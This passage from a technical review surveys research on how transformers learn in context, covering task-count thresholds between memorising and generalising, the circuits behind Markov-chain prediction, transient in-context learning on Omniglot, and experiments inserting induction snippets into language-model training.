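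With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer closely matched the memorising predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Just below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (about 16,000 and 33,000), training on more prompts per task moved the model away from ridge regression, while above the threshold it moved the model closer. Too little repetition can't explain the move towards ridge regression above the threshold, because a model trained on $2^{15}$ tasks sees each one about 3,900 times in the standard run of 128 million prompts.

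Raventós and colleagues call the result non-Bayesian because the model departs from Bayesian inference over its training tasks. Ridge regression is also Bayesian, but with a much wider prior. The finding qualifies the argument in the previous section that training on randomly chosen tasks should lead to the posterior average over those tasks. Here the transformers learned a solution that had a higher training loss but worked on new tasks.

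The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of input dimensions doubled, although the number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold. In a smaller model, extra layers or width raised it, as expected if memorising many tasks takes capacity. Training that smaller model for four times as long left its threshold unchanged, but much longer training might still change it.

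### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits behind memorising and generalising. Before training, they drew $K$ Markov chains at random, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had its own probabilities for moving between ten states. They then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from these chains.

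The model can identify which stored chain produced the sequence, or it can estimate probabilities from the sequence alone. In either case, it can count single states or pairs of neighbouring states. Two states, A and B, are enough to show how the four resulting strategies differ. Suppose the training set contains two chains:

| Current state | Chance of A next, chain 1 | Chance of A next, chain 2 |
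|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the long run, chain 1 spends 75% of its time in A and chain 2 spends 50%. The context is A B A B A B A B A, and the model has to predict what follows the last A:

| Strategy | Evidence from the context | Chance of A next |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising from single states | Five As and four Bs | $(5+1)/(9+2)=0.55$ |
| Generalising from pairs | B followed all four earlier As | $(0+1)/(4+2)=0.17$ |
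| Memorising, with single states | The counts favour chain 2 by about 2 to 1 | $0.32\times0.9+0.68\times0.3=0.49$ |
| Memorising, with pairs | The constant switching makes chain 2 almost certain | 0.30 |

(The generalising strategies add one to each count, so no state gets a probability of zero.)

If the sequence came from chain 2, the right answer is 0.30, and memorising with pairs gives it from only nine states. Generalising from pairs needs a longer sequence to get that close. But if the sequence came from a new chain that switches 95% of the time, the right answer is 0.05. Generalising from pairs reaches it with a long context, while memorising with pairs stays at 0.30.

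To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues mean-ablated the connections between components one at a time. Each strategy has its own circuit:

- *Generalising from single states.* The first attention layer averages evenly over the sequence, which gives the frequency of each state. The first MLP turns these frequencies into a prediction.
- *Memorising, with single states.* The model computes the same average, and the two MLPs combine it with the current state to retrieve a stored chain's probabilities.
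- *Generalising from pairs.* This is an induction circuit, which averages what followed every earlier occurrence of the current state.
- *Memorising, with pairs.* As in the induction circuit, the first attention layer copies each state's predecessor. The first MLP converts every neighbouring pair into a vector, the second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and the second MLP decodes the average.

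The last circuit computes

$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat\pi_n=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n)$$

where $\lambda$ is the vector for a pair of states, $\psi$ is the decoder and $\hat\pi_n$ is the prediction. The function $\lambda$ has to be nonlinear. If it were a sum of one term for each state, averaging would leave only single-state frequencies. Gibson and colleagues call $\varphi_n$ a task vector. When they patched it from a sequence of one chain into a sequence of another, the model predicted with the first chain's probabilities, much as Hendel and colleagues' patches changed the task in language models.

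Averaging doesn't require a model to look up particular earlier positions, and Gibson and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks could do it too. This may explain why Xie and colleagues' LSTM outperformed their transformers at identifying one of five concepts, even though Chan and colleagues' recurrent networks never beat chance at learning new characters from context. A running summary may be enough to identify a concept, but labelling a new character requires matching it to a particular drawing.

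### A race between circuits

All the models first learned to generalise from single states. With fewer than about 94 chains, they then began to memorise, first with single states and gradually with pairs. With more than 94, they switched abruptly to the induction circuit. The induction circuit takes about the same time to form whatever the number of chains, while memorising takes longer as the number grows. Gibson and colleagues therefore interpret the threshold, $K_1^*$, as the number of chains above which the induction circuit forms before the model can memorise.

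Suppose the model's prediction is a mixture of two circuits' predictions, $\hat\pi=\vartheta\hat\pi_a+(1-\vartheta)\hat\pi_b$. Gradient descent increases $\vartheta$ when circuit $a$ gives the correct state a higher probability than circuit $b$ does. The gradient reaching circuit $a$ is multiplied by $\vartheta$ and the gradient reaching $b$ by $1-\vartheta$, so the circuit with more weight also improves faster. A small early lead can decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would eventually have been better. Consistent with this, each of 64 runs with 94 chains and different random starting weights either formed the induction circuit early or hadn't formed it after 50,000 steps.

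Two interventions support the explanation. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit's previous-state attention roughly doubled $K_1^*$. This did not change what the model could represent, so a lack of capacity can't explain the increase. Giving the second MLP the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, which speeds up memorising, raised $K_1^*$ about tenfold.

The induction circuit forms abruptly because its two parts are of little use without each other. In a simplified transformer, one number controls how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and another controls how strictly the second layer matches states. When both are near zero, changing either one hardly affects the loss. Weak correlations in the sequences slowly push both numbers up until, because of the softmax, small increases have a large effect and the loss drops suddenly. Something similar could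 explain the jump that Olsson and colleagues saw in language models. However, the theory's prediction of how long the circuit takes to form held for plain gradient descent but not for more sophisticated optimisers.

### A limit on what the model can store

For a range of $K$ above 94, the induction circuit forms first, but the model later replaces it with memorising from pairs, which has a lower training loss. Gibson and colleagues propose that this stops happening above a further threshold, $K_2^*$. No finite run can show that a model will never memorise, so they measured how long the replacement took and extrapolated. The waiting time fitted

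$$\Delta\tau\sim(K_2^*-K)^{-2}$$

with $K_2^*\approx7{,}000$. According to this formula, the wait with 5,250 chains is four times as long as with 3,500. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains that the model memorises, gives about 5,000.

They suggest that the limit comes from the memorising circuit's capacity, and they tested this idea in a simplified version of the circuit. The number of chains it could usefully memorise grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, until the vector had about 100 components, enough to hold a full ten-by-ten table. Removing one layer from the decoder cut this number tenfold, while changing the depth of the network that encodes pairs had little effect. The bottleneck therefore seems to be retrieving a chain's probabilities rather than recognising the chain. The evidence for this limit in the full transformer is less direct, because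 both estimates of $K_2^*$ are extrapolations.

With enough chains and a large enough task vector, the stripped-down circuit also predicted new chains well, even though it had no induction head. A task vector alone therefore doesn't show that a model is recognising a task it has memorised.

### An ability that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on Omniglot sequences for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long as Chan and colleagues had. Every sequence was bursty, so the models could always get the right answer by copying from the context. Even so, accuracy on the in-context test rose to a peak and then fell, while the models slowly memorised more labels. The training loss continued to improve as accuracy fell, so the decline was not visible from the loss alone.

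Depth had no consistent effect on the decline in in-context learning. More characters made the decline more gradual, and a moderate Zipfian skew delayed it. The decline also appeared when the researchers replaced the drawings with token embeddings from LLaMA models. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, prevented the decline throughout training, but those models memorised almost nothing. This fits Raventós and colleagues' finding that weight decay lowers the number of tasks needed to generalise. The penalty helped when applied to the MLPs or the image encoder, but not when applied only to attention, which suggests that memorised labels had been competing with in-context learning.

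*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), a later study by several of the same researchers, examined what replaces in-context learning as it fades. The study used two-layer transformers without MLPs and sequences of two labelled drawings and a query. The models ended up with a hybrid strategy, in which they recall the memorised label but can use it only if it appears somewhere in the context. Suppose that training always pairs character X with label 24 and Y with 25, and a test prompt swaps the labels and asks about X. A model that learns from the context should answer 25, while the hybrid strategy gives 24. As training continued, the models went from mostly following the context on such prompts to always giving the memorised label.

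In both strategies, heads in the second layer attend to a label and copy it to the output. While the model learns from context, heads in the first layer copy each drawing into the label token after it, so the second layer can find the label whose drawing matches the query. Later, the first-layer heads attend to their own position instead, and the second layer finds the label that the weights associate with the query. Replacing the second layer in earlier versions of the model with the one from the end of training hardly changed their behaviour, except at the very start of training. Freezing the first layer at a given point stopped the model's strategy from changing. These good causal tests show that the change of strategy occurs in the first layer.

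Because the two strategies share the second layer, they help each other as well as compete, which the title calls "coopetition". In this set-up, in-context learning couldn't emerge quickly on its own, and the slow development of the hybrid strategy made it possible. The researchers also made in-context learning last by using the same drawing in the context and the query, instead of two drawings of the same character. This supports a suggestion from the 2023 paper that models rely on memorised labels in the long run because matching two different drawings is never perfect.

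### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to use the number of training tasks and the length of training to predict which strategy a model will use. They trained transformers on regression, classification, and estimating the proportions of each type of ball in an urn from a sample of draws. In all three, the models' outputs were mostly close to those of one of two ideal predictors, one using Bayesian inference over the training tasks and the other over the whole distribution that the tasks came from.

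In their account, a model's prediction is an average of these two, weighted by how well each fits the training data and how simple it is. A simplified version of the trade-off is

$$\text{log-odds of memorising}=n\,\Delta-C$$

where $n$ is the amount of training data, $\Delta$ is memorising's advantage in loss per observation, and $C$ is its extra complexity. Early in training, $n$ is small and the simpler, generalising strategy wins. Memorising takes over when $n$ exceeds $C/\Delta$. More tasks increase $C$, because there is more to store, and reduce $\Delta$, because the training tasks cover the whole distribution better. If doubling the number of tasks doubled $C$ and halved $\Delta$, the takeover would require four times as much data. Wurgaft and colleagues did find that the time before memorising took over grew faster than in proportion to the number of tasks.

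Their full formula has three free parameters and predicts the transformers' outputs almost perfectly, including in conditions they didn't use to fit it. It explains why a model would first learn a strategy with a higher loss and then abandon it. But it probably isn't the whole explanation. Gibson and colleagues changed which strategy won by slowing one circuit's learning. This doesn't change how well the strategies fit or how complex they are, unless complexity includes how quickly a strategy can be learned. The simplified formula also implies that memorising eventually wins whenever its loss is even slightly lower, which conflicts with a fixed limit like $K_2^*$.

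### How much carries over to language models

Ordinary text has the properties that favoured in-context learning in Chan and colleagues' experiments, since rare names and terms tend to recur within a document. The thresholds are much harder to apply to ordinary text because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, it isn't clear how to divide a text corpus into tasks, let alone count them.

It is also unclear whether in-context learning fades in language models. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the large vocabulary and Zipfian distribution of text could be delaying the fading. In the Pythia checkpoints that Yin and Steinhardt studied, function-vector heads kept strengthening until the end of training, which is some evidence against fading at that scale. Some induction heads did turn into function-vector heads, which indicates a change of strategy. Gao and Gao's OLMo-2 results also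 suggest that looking up labels by class develops after copying.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether training data that strengthen induction also improve few-shot performance. They trained language models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile, and inserted snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. One variant reversed the order of the repeated tokens, and another mixed the two directions. At first, snippets came before half of the natural texts, but this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. Models of the same size used the same compute, so the snippets displaced some natural text.

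On 14 standard benchmarks, the snippets made almost no difference. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text scored 24.2 on average, and the best model trained with snippets scored 24.3. These benchmarks may have been too hard for such small models, because the natural-text model already scored 22.7 at 0.13 billion parameters. On 19 of Todd and colleagues' tasks, the models were about equal at the two smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly better at 1 billion. The snippets also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text at every size.

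Sabry and Belz then ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, the top 2% in each layer, which in models this small presumably means one head per layer. Each cell shows the relative change in accuracy on Todd and colleagues' tasks, first for these heads and then for the same number of random heads:

| Training data | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6% / +17.0% | −14.6% / −4.2% | −19.5% / −4.0% |
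| With repeated snippets | −4.9% / +7.3% | −10.3% / +3.8% | −14.5% / −2.6% |
| With reversed snippets | −5.3% / +5.3% | −8.3% / −1.2% | −12.9% / +0.7% |
| With both | −19.2% / 0.0% | −12.5% / 0.0% | −8.7% / −4.0% |

Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text makes models depend more on their induction heads, while the repeated snippets create redundant ones. The random ablations make this less certain. At 0.5 billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered the natural-text model's score by 10.4 points more than removing random heads did, but the difference was 14.1 points for the model trained with repeated snippets. The results also seem noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest model produced a 17% gain. And unlike Yin and Steinhardt, Sabry and Belz didn't exclude function-vector heads from the ablations, so some of the drop may come from removing those.

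The snippets also didn't strengthen induction at every model size. In the two smaller models, they made induction heads appear in earlier layers, but at 1 billion parameters, induction peaked higher and in earlier layers in the model trained on natural text. That model also had better few-shot performance, so the result at this size isn't evidence that stronger induction fails to help. The results at the smaller sizes suggest that more induction activity alone doesn't improve few-shot accuracy. Sabry and Belz analysed only the final checkpoints, so the snippets could have sped up in-context learning early in training without leaving a lasting advantage.
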